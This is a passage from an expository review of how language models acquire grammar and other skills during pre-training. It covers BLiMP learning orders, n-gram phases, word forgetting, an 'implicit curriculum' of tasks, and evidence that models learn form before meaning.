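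Some of the falling accuracy curves probably come from shortcuts like the preference for "she" over "herself". For example, a model can score well on a paradigm that tests the rule that "ever" needs a negation just by preferring "not ever" to "probably ever". Its accuracy can then drop once other cues affect its choices, even though it is getting better at English.

These clusters come from a small model that never averaged more than 67%. A better model may eventually improve on the paradigms where this one did not, though not on all of them. Renduchintala and Bhatia trained a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on ten billion tokens of web text, and it still scored well below chance on a paradigm about quantifiers in sentences with "there".

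### The effect of the training text

The models might be similar because they trained on similar text. The LSTM and Transformer-XL from other groups had trained on Wikipedia, as had most of Choshen and colleagues' models. The outside GPT-2 had trained on web pages and was the least similar of the three outside models.

To check this, Choshen and colleagues trained three more 4-layer GPT-2s, one each on web pages, film subtitles and news. The performance vectors of models trained on different texts were less alike than those of models that differed only in seed, but they became more alike as training went on. One plausible reason is that models rely early on word frequencies and common phrases, which vary a lot between subtitles and an encyclopedia, and later on the rules of agreement, which hardly vary.

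They also repeated the comparison with the outside models, using the 4-layer GPT-2 that had trained on web pages. The large GPT-2 was still the least similar to it, so shared training text is not why the LSTM matched better. The gap in accuracy is a more likely reason, since the 4-layer model at its best was about three points behind the LSTM and more than fourteen behind the large GPT-2.

### How much of the order belongs to BLiMP

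Some of the agreement between models may come from BLiMP paradigms that word frequency alone decides. A unigram model solves eight paradigms (seven perfectly and one with 98.1% accuracy) and gets another eight completely wrong. The 4-layer GPT-2 succeeded from the start on six of the eight that the unigram model solves, and it started at 0% on three of the eight that the unigram model gets wrong.

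A few extreme scores shared by two models can produce a high correlation between them. Suppose word frequency decides the result on nine paradigms, so both models score 100% on six of them and 0% on the other three. On the remaining 58 paradigms their scores are unrelated, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 15 points. The Pearson correlation would still be about 0.61, at the lower end of what Choshen and colleagues found for the outside models.

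This is probably not the whole explanation. Choshen and colleagues reached similar conclusions with Spearman's rank correlation, which would be only about 0.35 in the same example. Word frequency also affects the network less than the example assumes, since the 4-layer model did well from the start on four of the eight paradigms where the unigram model scores zero.

Choshen and colleagues address this worry by comparing GPT-2 with 5-gram models. At a similar average, the 5-gram profile did not match GPT-2's, whether the 5-gram model was built from the same Wikipedia text and books or from news.

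This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that BLiMP imposes the same profile on any model with a given average. It is weaker evidence against the possibility that neural networks share shortcuts that a 5-gram model lacks. A 5-gram model can't use anything more than four words back, so it would fail some paradigms that a network might solve by, for example, noticing a plural noun anywhere earlier in the sentence. A more direct check would be to recalculate the correlations without the paradigms where word frequency determines the answer, but Choshen and colleagues do not report doing this.

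### Recurrent, masked and state-space models since then

Later work has made some of the missing comparisons, but mostly between models that had finished training. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) compares LSTMs and transformers trained on the same texts, which removes one of the main differences between Choshen and colleagues' models and the outside LSTM. Over all the training texts, the LSTMs averaged 70.4% on BLiMP and the transformers 71.9%. Some of the texts had been filtered to remove direct evidence about a particular contrast. On the targeted contrasts, the LSTMs averaged 66.7% and the transformers 68.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

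With equal amounts of training text, the two architectures reach nearly the same average score. If learning is one-dimensional, they should also succeed on the same paradigms, but average scores can't show whether they do or in what order each learned them.

For masked models, the closest evidence comes from models trained on different amounts of text. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020), agreement improved most steeply, with nearly all of the gain between one million and ten million words. This fits the pattern in GPT-2, where morphological paradigms improved early and together. However, the study compares separate, fully trained models, and a broad resemblance between groups of paradigms is much weaker evidence than a correlation across all 67 paradigms.

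A masked model can use the words on both sides of a gap, so the contrasts that are easy for it may differ from those that are easy for a model that predicts from left to right. Few researchers have looked into this. Only 13% of the studies that Graichen and colleagues reviewed tested both kinds of model.

A proper test would now be easiest with state-space models. Michaelov and colleagues released 73 checkpoints for each run of their matched transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, 1,314 in total, and believe these are the first public ones for Mamba and RWKV. All three designs split text into tokens in the same way, which solves the problem that prevented an exact comparison with Transformer-XL.

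However, Michaelov and colleagues report BLiMP results only as an overall accuracy for each model. As of December 2026, no published study appears to track the order in which Mamba or RWKV models learn the individual paradigms. Michaelov and colleagues did find that the three designs give very similar probabilities to words in ordinary sentences, with correlations of at least 0.93 from step 80 onwards. This makes a shared order more plausible but doesn't establish it. A correlation over many different words mostly reflects large differences, such as those between common and rare words. A minimal pair often depends on a small difference between two forms of the same word, so two models can get different results on it even when their probabilities are otherwise very similar.

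The checkpoints also stop after 4,000 steps, or about two billion tokens. Comparing them could show whether the architectures learn the same grammatical contrasts first, but perhaps not whether they learn the later ones in the same order.

The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly contest to train language models on at most 100 million words, is producing more material for comparing architectures. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new rule requiring entrants to submit checkpoints every million words up to ten million, every ten million up to 100 million, and every 100 million up to a billion. The count can pass 100 million because models may read the same text several times. The 2026 call, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, keeps the requirement. The winning entries in 2025 included a diffusion model and a mixture-of-experts model,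 which sends each token through only some parts of the network.

Contest entries usually differ in several ways at once, so the organisers' baseline models may be more useful here. Three of them share an architecture and training text but differ in how much of their training is next-word prediction (about 94%, half or 6%), with masked prediction making up the rest. Ranking the paradigms for these three would show whether the prediction task itself changes the order.

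### Characters instead of word pieces

The design choice that so far most clearly seems to change the course of learning is how text is split into tokens, rather than the design of the network. Most models receive text as subwords, which are whole words or frequent pieces of words. A character model receives one character at a time and must also learn which sequences of characters are words.

In *Subword models struggle with word learning, but surprisal hides it*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß trained subword and character models in three sizes on the same ten million words. At each size, the two kinds of model had the same number of layers and the same width, but the subword models had a vocabulary of 8,002 tokens and the character models had 102. To test word knowledge separately from grammar, they gave the models pairs such as "sending" and the invented "monding", each preceded only by a space,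 and checked which word each model assigned the higher probability.

The character models learned to recognise common words very quickly, and by the end they recognised 98% to 99% of them. Their grammar improved later, if at all. In the subword models, word recognition and grammar improved together, and even the largest model recognised only 84% of the common words. Whether a model learns words before grammar or alongside it therefore depends on how its text is tokenised.

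It is less clear whether tokenisation also changes the order in which models learn grammatical phenomena. Two of the three character models ended close to chance on BLiMP, at 52.7% and 51.1%, so they provide little evidence about order. The largest character model reached 62.1%, compared with 64.6% for the largest subword model.

Bunzeck and Zarrieß calculated how recognition of common words correlated with performance on each BLiMP phenomenon over the course of training, and the results hint at a difference between subword and character models. For ellipsis (leaving out words that the listener can fill in), the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.90 in all three subword models, but −0.91, −0.29 and 0.18 in the character models, from smallest to largest. The smallest character model got worse at ellipsis as it got better at recognising words, while every subword model improved at both.

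These correlations don't measure timing, though. Any two scores that rise throughout training have a rank correlation of 1, even if one rises mostly at the start and the other mostly at the end. The contrast between the two kinds of model also shrinks as the character models get larger, so it could come from how much grammar each model learned rather than the order in which it learned it.

With more training text, the difference in final scores almost disappears. Bunzeck and Zarrieß also tested two GPT-2 models trained on 100 million words, and the subword model scored 77.8% on BLiMP while the character model scored 77.4%. These two would be a much better pair for comparing the order in which models learn grammar, but their developers did not release any checkpoints.

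## From word frequency to longer word sequences

Early in pre-training, a language model predicts words mostly by how common they are. A little later, its predictions resemble those of a bigram model, which uses only the previous word, then those of n-gram models with longer and longer contexts. Researchers have seen versions of this sequence in LSTMs, transformers, Mamba and RWKV, and it is probably the best-replicated result about how language models change during pre-training. However, it concerns words in ordinary text, and it only partly explains the order in which models learn grammatical contrasts.

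### The first evidence

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, noticed the pattern in an LSTM that predicted text one character at a time. For comparison, they trained simple networks that received only the last few characters. In the first few iterations, the LSTM's predictions were most like those of the network that received one character. They then became most like those of the networks that received two, three and four characters, in that order.

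Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, found the first two steps of the sequence at the level of words. They trained an LSTM, a version of it that reads in both directions, a GPT-2 and a BERT, and measured how far each network's predictions were from those of an n-gram model. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ (P(w) / Q(w))

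Here P(w) is the n-gram model's probability for word w, Q(w) is the network's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two models give every word the same probability.

In all four networks, the divergence from the unigram model fell and then rose. The divergence from the bigram model kept falling after the networks had started to move away from the unigram model, and rose only later. Its initial fall is little evidence that the networks were learning word pairs, because a network that matches word frequencies automatically gets closer to a bigram model too.

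This is easy to understand for an LSTM, which reads one word after another. It is more surprising for GPT-2 and BERT, which start with random position embeddings and have no built-in preference for neighbouring words.

Rare words provide the clearest sign of a frequency phase. Before training, each word had a surprisal of about 14.9 bits, the value for random guessing. A word that occurs once in a million has a surprisal of 19.9 bits if predicted from frequency alone, so a network that learns word frequencies must get worse at predicting it. Chang and Bergen saw this with "lollipop" in the LSTM. Its surprisal first rose above the level of guessing, towards the value its frequency would give, which a general improvement in prediction could not explain, and then fell.

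### Five runs of GPT-2

Chang and colleagues extended the comparison to 5-grams. They trained GPT-2 five times on 5.1 billion tokens of web text, with a different seed and shuffle each time. At each of 222 checkpoints, they calculated the surprisal of one million tokens in context, from text the models had not trained on.

The models' surprisals correlated most strongly with those of a unigram model at around step 1,000. The correlations with 2-, 3-, 4- and 5-gram models then peaked in that order.

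The models were already producing phrases like "of the first" at step 1,000, even though that was when they best matched plain word frequency. The sampling method is probably part of the reason. Chang and colleagues used a low "temperature" of 0.3, which exaggerates differences in probability, so that a word twice as probable as another becomes about ten times as likely to appear. Even a weak influence of the previous word then shows up clearly in the text.

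Repetition declined slowly after that. At step 10,000, 10.8% of completions contained a three-word phrase at least three times. By step one million the figure was 4.7%, and the models could write several coherent sentences in a row.

### Frequency and the time a word is learned

Chang and colleagues then asked which properties of a word and its context predict when a model learns it. They counted each occurrence of a word as learned at the step where its surprisal had fallen halfway from chance to its lowest value, and used linear regression to predict the logarithm of that step. The word's log-frequency alone explained 76% of the variance. Adding five more predictors, including the word's 5-gram probability, the length of the context and the part of speech, raised this only to 78%.

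The other properties of the learning curves were much less dependent on frequency:

| Property of the curve | Variance explained by log-frequency | Added by 5-gram probability | All six predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the word is learned | 76.3% | 0.1 points | 78.1% |
| Final surprisal | 26.8% | 32.5 points | 61.2% |
| Amount of forgetting | 8.3% | 14.9 points | 27.2% |
| Differences between runs | 19.5% | 4.2 points | 28.1% |

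Frequency is therefore a good guide to when a model learns a word, but a poor one to how well it eventually predicts that word in a given sentence.

Frequency strongly affects when a word is learned partly because of how "learned" is defined. Suppose two words both reach a lowest surprisal of 3.6 bits, so that each counts as learned once its surprisal falls to 9.6 bits. If the first makes up 1% of all text, frequency alone gives it a surprisal of 6.6 bits, and it counts as learned as soon as the model has picked up word frequencies. If the second makes up 0.01%, frequency alone gives it 13.3 bits, which is above the threshold, so the model must also learn something about the contexts where the word occurs. A word like "the" can therefore count as learned before the model has learned anything about where it belongs in a sentence.

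Chang and Bergen found an even stronger relationship in their four networks, where log-frequency explained 91% to 94% of the variance, compared with about 1% in children. They studied 611 words from a checklist of children's vocabulary and averaged each word's surprisal over up to 512 occurrences, which removes much of the variation between contexts. In all four networks, "a", "and" and "the" were among the first words learned, and "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra" were among the last.

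These regressions describe learning times that have already been observed. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) did the harder task of predicting them in advance, though for facts. It used unigram, bigram and trigram statistics measured before training to predict the learning curves of new facts at three model sizes, and explained 78% to 79% of their variance. The predicted learning times were typically off by a factor of a little under two. This suggests that statistics on short word sequences in the training text help predict when learning happens, though facts may behave differently from grammar.

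### Transformers, Mamba and RWKV

The broadest study of n-gram phases is by Michaelov and colleagues, who analysed 1,418 checkpoints from three groups of models:

- Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including ten runs of each of the five smallest sizes
- two sizes of GPT-2, with four runs each
- the matched transformer, Mamba and RWKV models, six runs of each, which received identical text in identical order for any given seed.

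The test material was about 78,000 words, each in a different sentence from the web. None of the sentences appeared in the models' training text, so no model could have memorised them. Michaelov and colleagues recorded the probability each checkpoint assigned to each word and compared it with n-gram probabilities calculated from the model's training text.

If a five-word sequence did not occur in that text, they dropped the earliest word, estimated the probability from the shorter sequence and multiplied it by 0.4. Suppose "the old lighthouse keeper smiled" never occurs, but "old lighthouse keeper" occurs 60 times and "smiled" follows it three times. The estimate for "smiled" is then 0.4 × 3/60, or 0.02.

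In every type of model, the correlations with n-gram probabilities peaked in order of length, from one word to five. The correlations with shorter n-grams fell as those with longer ones rose.

From step 80 onwards, the correlation between the matched models' probabilities was at least 0.93, even for pairs that differed in both seed and architecture. Some of this agreement is unsurprising, since any two models that follow word frequency must resemble each other. But the correlation stayed high after the influence of frequency had declined.

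### Three influences and three phases

Simple correlations can't separate the effects of short and long n-grams, because common words tend to have high 5-gram probabilities too. A model might appear to follow one when it is really following the other. Michaelov and colleagues therefore fitted a regression at each checkpoint:

log P_model(w) = β₀ + β₁ log P₁(w) + β₂ log P₅(w) + β₃ sim(w, context)

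P₁ is the word's frequency and P₅ is its probability given the previous four words. The last term is the word's similarity in meaning to its context. To calculate it, they used existing word vectors, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways, and compared the word's vector with the average vector of the preceding words. "Pilot" would score higher in a sentence about airports than in one about cooking. They put all the variables on the same scale, so each coefficient shows how strongly a model's predictions depend on one term when the other two are held constant.

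The coefficients went through three phases:

| Phase | Word frequency (β₁) | 5-gram probability (β₂) | Similarity to context (β₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises steeply from about zero | falls slightly below zero | rises |
| 2 | falls | rises steeply | varies, sometimes with a small dip |
| 3 | levels off | levels off | levels off above zero |

When frequency had its greatest influence, the three variables explained 86% to 98% of the variance in a model's log-probabilities, depending on the model. The fit then worsened but never fell below 50%, even in the 12-billion-parameter Pythia. Only the earliest checkpoints had a lower fit, up to step 32 in most models and step 128 in the smallest. The results hardly changed when Michaelov and colleagues used n-gram counts from a different corpus or tested the regressions on new words.

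Even late in training, word frequency still influenced the models, which gave common words a higher probability than the 5-gram statistics and the context would justify.

### Differences in timing and size

All these models went through the phases in the same order, but not at the same times. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, whereas the larger of the two GPT-2 sizes generally entered them later.

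The amount of text doesn't explain the timing either. Pythia trains on about two million tokens per step, and the other models in the study on about half a million. The other models generally reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia, but they should have needed four times as many if the phases depended on how much text a model had processed. The number of steps is a better guide than the number of tokens, but not an exact one. Chang and colleagues' models, which processed only about 33,000 tokens per step, took about 1,000 steps to reach their peak similarity to a unigram model. These groups of models also differ in training text and other settings, and nobody seems to have varied those factors one at a time.

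Size had a more consistent effect on how far the models moved from word frequency toward longer sequences. The smaller models ended up nearly as strongly correlated with 5-grams as the larger ones, but they stayed closer to word frequency and bigrams. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that small models may lack the capacity to use longer contexts as well as large models do. By the end, the three variables also explained less about the largest models, which were already doing better on standard benchmarks and so had probably learned patterns that the regression doesn't include.

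### Resembling an n-gram model and working like one

A correlation with n-gram probabilities does not show that a network calculates n-grams, because real text follows n-gram statistics by definition and even a perfect model of English would correlate with them. The rising correlation with 5-grams is therefore only weak evidence. The temporary phases are more informative, because we would not expect a model that is simply getting better at English to match word frequency closely and then move away from it.

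Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, tested this more directly with artificial text. They made one kind by drawing each word at random according to its frequency in Pythia's training corpus, which produces text with normal word frequencies and no other structure. They made a second kind with a bigram model. A network that relies only on word frequency should do well on the first kind, because that text preserves the frequencies.

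Pythia's loss reached its first low point on the unigram text before it did on the bigram text, and both low points fell between steps 64 and 256. Both losses then rose until about step 1,000. By that time the models were predicting patterns that the artificial text did not contain. The seed had very little effect on these curves.

Later in training, the losses fell again in all but the smallest models. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia, predictions improved over the course of each artificial passage at late checkpoints but not at early ones. This suggests that the model had begun adapting to the strange text as it went along, so the fall in loss was probably not a return to simple statistics.

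Some evidence also comes from inside the networks. In *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), Chang and Bergen identified a set of parameters in trained transformers that is both necessary and sufficient for bigram predictions, which rely on two-word statistics. It is still unknown whether Mamba and RWKV contain a similar set.

### Words that models learn, lose and learn again

Average surprisal falls smoothly during training, but the surprisal of a word in a particular sentence often rises and falls several times. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, from a web page about a software tool called fastlane, the models had to predict "lane" after "fast". None of the five runs reliably retained this prediction.

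To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues smoothed each curve and added up all its rises. They looked at 269 occurrences that were among the most forgotten but also among the best predicted by the end of training. In 92% of them, surprisal suddenly rose by more than 2.5 bits and later recovered. A rise of 2.5 bits cuts the model's probability for the word to less than a fifth of its previous value.

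A model can "forget" some words, becoming worse at predicting them, while it improves overall. A common word in an unusual position can be easier to predict from frequency than from context, so its surprisal may rise when the model starts to use context. This probably explains some of the early cases. Of the 122 improbable occurrences that only seemed to be learned early, 89% reached their lowest surprisal in the first 1,000 steps and then became much harder for the models to predict.

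These rises and falls were very similar across the five runs. For a typical occurrence, the curve from a second run matched the curve from the first more closely than did the curves of 99.93% of other occurrences. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found similar consistency in a much larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The loss on a given token tended to drop at about the same time in each of three runs. It generally dropped later for tokens that depend on longer contexts, which fits the n-gram phases.

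Wang and colleagues describe learning as more step-like than Chang and colleagues do, with loss that plateaus, drops fairly quickly and plateaus again. This is partly because Wang and colleagues fitted each token's loss with a single S-shaped curve, which can represent a lasting rise or fall but not a rise followed by a fall.

Chang and colleagues use the similarity between runs to argue that some learning depends on earlier learning. The training text is shuffled into a different order for each run, so the text around step 20,000 is the same kind of text as at step 1. If the same prediction suddenly improves at about the same point in every run, no particular passage can be the cause. Earlier training must have changed the model in a way that made the improvement possible.

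The argument is convincing, but the "state" does not have to be another linguistic skill. All five runs also used the same schedule for how much the weights change at each step. A network could also make slow progress on a single skill for a long time before its predictions visibly change. To show that one skill depends on another, researchers would have to prevent a model from learning the first and see whether it still learns the second.

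Evanson and colleagues found that models began to improve on most of their grammatical tests almost immediately and in parallel, which is some evidence against strict dependence in grammar. Chang and colleagues accept this and suggest that the dependencies may involve skills outside syntax, or smaller components of syntactic skills.

### What n-gram phases explain about grammar

If a model goes through a bigram phase, it should then prefer whichever sentence in a minimal pair has the more common word pairs. It would appear to learn some contrasts very early and start out wrong on others. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* proposes that misleading word pairs can also cause lasting errors, an idea it calls the Bigram Hypothesis.

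One of its examples is this pair:

- Patrick is irritating to talk to.
- Patrick is about to talk to.

The second sentence is ungrammatical because "talk to" lacks an object. But in a large corpus of American English, "about" follows "is" 649 times as often as "irritating" does, and this difference outweighs everything else in a bigram calculation. The ungrammatical sentence has a bigram perplexity of 96, compared with 1,351 for the grammatical one. A model in its bigram phase would therefore assign a much higher probability to the ungrammatical sentence, because detecting the error requires relating words that are further apart.

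In the paper, a transformer trained on 100 million words preferred the ungrammatical sentences in 24 BLiMP paradigms both early and late in training. Ten of these paradigms were unsuitable for testing the hypothesis, because the model's preference was too weak or the sentences were badly matched. The hypothesis fitted 12 of the other 14, as well as all 30 suitable paradigms on which the model was right both early and late.

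That success rate is striking, but the researchers judged for themselves which word pairs were more common, and did so after sorting the paradigms by outcome. They had not yet tested the hypothesis with a bigram model. They also left out the nine paradigms on which the model started out wrong and later recovered, which would be more informative about the order of learning.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, it can't explain the whole order, because it makes no prediction about contrasts where both sentences have equally common word pairs. Many of the more interesting contrasts also depend on words that are far apart. Longer n-grams don't solve this, since GPT-2 and a 5-gram model succeeded on different paradigms in Choshen and colleagues' comparison.

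It is also unclear whether models always have to learn local patterns first. Michaelov and colleagues suggest that a model trained to predict the next word may have to go through n-gram phases. But *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) found a different order in transformers trained on small artificial languages. These models learned the most global dependency first and the more local ones later. They also learned broad word categories before the subcategories within them. The equivalent in English would be learning where nouns can go before distinguishing singular nouns from plural ones. Early in training, the models predicted sequences that fitted the broad categories but never occurred in their training text. A pure n-gram model would not generalise in this way, because it can only count sequences it has already encountered.

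## What is learned after grammar

Models get most of BLiMP right early in pre-training. Oba and Sugawara found in *CxMP* (2026) that OLMo-2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, reaches about 80% accuracy after some 50 billion tokens. The trillions of tokens that follow add only one or two points, while the models keep improving at other skills, such as translation, arithmetic and working out what certain constructions mean. There is fairly good evidence that different models learn these skills in a similar order too, but how similar depends heavily on the definition of "learned".

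### The implicit curriculum hypothesis

Liu and colleagues propose that pre-training follows an "implicit curriculum", in which different models learn skills in the same stable order, with simple skills before the skills built from them. The curriculum is implicit because nobody arranges the training text to produce it.

To test this, they wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string, turning "run" into "running" and translating "hello" into French. Another 38 tasks chain simple ones together. For example, the model must turn "run" into "RUNNING", or translate "hola" into English and spell the result backwards.

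The main comparison covers ten models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters: three sizes of OLMo-2, one OLMo-3, four sizes of Pythia, and two models from the LLM360 project, Amber and Crystal. Crystal's training text contained much more code than Amber's. Liu and colleagues tested about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion tokens of training (Pythia's runs end at 300 billion). They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where the model reached 80% accuracy.

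The models first learned to copy and to answer simple questions about which person a pronoun refers to. They next learned to change letters to upper or lower case, then to change word forms, such as "run" to "running", and then to translate. They learned multi-step arithmetic and other hard tasks last, if at all.

The average rank correlation over all 45 pairs of models was 0.81. The lowest, 0.64, was between the smallest Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, and the highest was 0.93. Amber and Crystal reached 0.87, although they were trained on different texts.

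The tasks' wide range of difficulty probably raises the correlation of 0.81. They run from copying eight letters to solving puzzles from aptitude tests, and almost any two models would learn those in the same order. The 0.81 is therefore not stronger evidence of a shared order than Evanson and colleagues' 0.74, which came from grammatical contrasts that are much more alike.

*Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used some of the same tasks to compare four models with identical architecture and training text. Three of the models first trained on symbols: nested brackets, simple algorithms such as sorting, or logical proofs. The orders in which the four models learned the tasks had pairwise correlations of 0.56 to 0.90. Training on symbols first may have changed the order, but each correlation is based on only 10 to 15 tasks and one run per model. With so few tasks, a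 measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to above 0.8.

### How much the threshold matters

Liu and colleagues repeated their analysis for nine of the models with other definitions of "learned":

| A task counts as learned at | Average correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| 80% accuracy, three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
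| 50% of the model's best score | 0.53 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| 80% of the model's best score | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.77 |

They prefer absolute thresholds. A relative threshold depends on a model's best score, so a weak model can pass it early without being able to do the task. An absolute threshold set above chance marks the point where the model's method for the task starts to work.

The argument about weak models is right, and the detailed results support it. Agreement falls most between models of very unequal strength. Between the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia and the largest OLMo-2, it drops from 0.72 at 50% accuracy to 0.08 at 80% of the best score. Between OLMo-2 7B and OLMo-3 7B, which are much closer in ability, it drops only from 0.92 to 0.77.

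Every model reaches 80% of its best score no later than it reaches the best score itself, so their other objection, that a strong model may never reach a relative threshold, is mistaken.

Absolute thresholds also have problems. Ties between unlearned tasks inflate the correlation. This is probably not the main reason for the gap, because lowering the threshold from 80% to 50% leaves fewer tasks unlearned, yet agreement rose, although more tasks may then tie for first place. Small tests are also easy to pass by luck. One logic task has only 12 true-or-false items, so a model that guesses has a 2% chance of getting at least ten right at any one checkpoint, and about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 20 checkpoints.

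On balance, absolute thresholds are better for finding when a model becomes able to do something. But the claim that models share an order should be limited to the order in which they gain abilities, because the order in which they approach their own best performance varies much more between models.

### Do composite tasks come after their components?

The other half of the hypothesis has weaker support. In 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues report, the composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. In 19 it appeared before one component, and in three before both.

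Some of the 54 are easy passes, because a tie counts as a success and ties are likely when checkpoints are tens of billions of tokens apart. A composite task that the model never learns also passes, since it can't be learned before its components. Twelve of the 38 composite tasks end by spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on those mostly stayed at zero throughout training.

Task design may partly explain the exceptions. All three cases where the model learned the composite task before either of its components involve finding a first letter. In the simple version, the model gets a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and must answer "t". In the composite versions, it gets a single word, such as "AFGHANISTAN", and must answer "a", which may be easier. Another task is to give the last letter of a word after reversing it. That is the word's first letter, so the model can answer without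 reversing anything.

Liu and colleagues state that they designed these dependencies and do not claim that they exist inside the models. The results fit the idea that models generally learn harder tasks later, but they are not good evidence that a model builds the harder skills out of the simpler ones.

### Why copying comes first

Copying may come first partly because of how the tests work. Each prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new input, and the model must produce exactly the right answer. To pass any of the tasks, it must pick up a pattern from the examples. Copying requires little more than that, because the answer is already in the prompt. The same is true of the early pronoun questions, where the answer is one of the names in the sentence.

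The test format can affect when a model appears to learn word forms. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* gave Pythia models no solved examples and compared the probabilities they assigned to endings such as "I love books." and "I love book." Their preference for the correct forms levelled off after one to ten billion tokens. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints in a Pythia run would be 15 billion tokens apart, so the models probably knew most common word forms by the first or second checkpoint. The place of word forms in the implicit curriculum therefore shows when a model can turn "run" into "running" on request, which may be long after it learned to use "running" correctly.

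The prompt format can't explain the whole order, since translation uses the same kind of prompt as changing a letter to upper case but is learned much later. But to find out whether copying comes first, researchers would also have to test it and the other skills by probability, which Liu and colleagues do not report doing.

### Predicting when a task is learned

Liu and colleagues also looked for the order inside the models. For each task, they took the prompts that a model answered correctly and averaged its internal activity at the point where the answer begins. This average is a list of numbers, called a function vector, that represents the task. They then predicted the learning curve of one composite task from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks whose vectors were similar to its own.

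The predictions were quite good. R² averaged between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model, and predicted accuracy was off by 7 to 20 percentage points on average. R² here is a squared correlation, so it measures whether a predicted curve has the right shape but not whether it has the right height.

When Liu and colleagues predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone, R² often changed little, but the average error grew by another 13.5 points. So composite tasks share something that their components don't capture. The method needs correct answers from the model to calculate a vector, so it can't forecast when a model will learn something it can't yet do.

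### Form before meaning

Researchers often distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is getting the form of language right, from functional competence, which includes reasoning and world knowledge. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) describes formal competence as relatively easy for language models to learn.

Several studies fit the view that models learn grammar before other abilities. Cheng and colleagues' models reached about 80% on BLiMP within 10 to 25 billion tokens and then levelled off, while their scores on Liu and colleagues' tasks kept rising for the full 100 billion. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) reports that the grammar of a model's own writing improved sharply between 5 and 13 billion tokens, with no such jump at that point on tests of mathematics, world knowledge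 and common sense. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model scored 82.4% on BLiMP and 75.7% on a set of functional tests, but that study compared models of different sizes, not stages of training.

These comparisons are between grammar and very different skills. A closer test is whether a model learns the form of a construction before its meaning.

Oba and Sugawara tested models on the meanings of nine English constructions. One item begins "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma." Two statements can follow, one that helping Emma is more difficult and one that helping Lisa is, and a model passes if it gives the first a higher probability. In the OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, accuracy on these items rose slowly from about 10 billion tokens until the end of training, long after BLiMP accuracy had levelled off.

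The models seem to have relied on shortcuts while learning. Given the sentence "Gianna left Nancy with a receipt," a model might correctly pick Gianna as the one who provided the receipt, but also pick her as the one who received it, or keep picking her when the names are swapped. Oba and Sugawara measured this bias as the difference in accuracy between such versions. The bias was small at first, when the models were mostly guessing, then grew, and finally shrank as their answers improved.

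In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at "let alone" and three similar phrases ("much less", "not to mention" and "never mind"). A typical item is "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one", followed by either "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one" or the same sentence with "harder".

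A model could get this right from knowing about rocks, without understanding "let alone". Scivetti and colleagues therefore calculated the preference for the sensible continuation,

Δ = surprisal("harder" sentence) − surprisal("easier" sentence)

and compared it with the preference after a control sentence with "or" in place of "let alone". The model passes if

Δ(let alone) > Δ(or)

If the model prefers "easier" by one bit after "or" and by two bits after "let alone", the phrase "let alone" has strengthened the preference. The tests of form covered rules such as the need for a negation. "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is ungrammatical because it has none.

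Over 19 checkpoints of Pythia-12B, accuracy on form peaked much earlier than accuracy on meaning, and the BLiMP score levelled off well before accuracy on meaning rose above chance. Gains in accuracy on meaning from one checkpoint to the next correlated with gains in knowledge of physical relations (0.48), but hardly at all with gains on BLiMP. Two smaller models from the Ettin family showed a similar but noisier pattern.

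The two studies make a good case that models can use these constructions grammatically before they reliably draw the right conclusions from them. The length of the delay depends on the test. Scivetti and colleagues point out that their tests of form and meaning differ in kind, and that a better test of meaning might show it emerging earlier. Better test items have already led to better results once. The small model in an earlier study failed a test that compared things like an orange crate and a green crate, where the difference doesn't make either one harder to lift. With the new items, some models with only about 400 million parameters succeeded.

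The claim that models learn grammar first is also true only on average. Llama-3 70B still scored near chance on four BLiMP paradigms at the end of training, so models learn some grammatical contrasts only after learning a great deal about meaning, or never learn them.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* reports that Pythia's internal vectors for words settled only after 100 billion tokens, long after its preference for correct word forms did. The paper treats this as the point where meaning stabilises, but it measured how similar each vector was to its final version, and vectors can keep drifting without any change in what the model has learned about a word.

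### Two phases or three

In the same study, Pythia and five GPT-2 runs with different seeds learned word forms in three phases (slow start, fast learning, plateau). OLMo-2 seemed to have only two, with no separate slow start.

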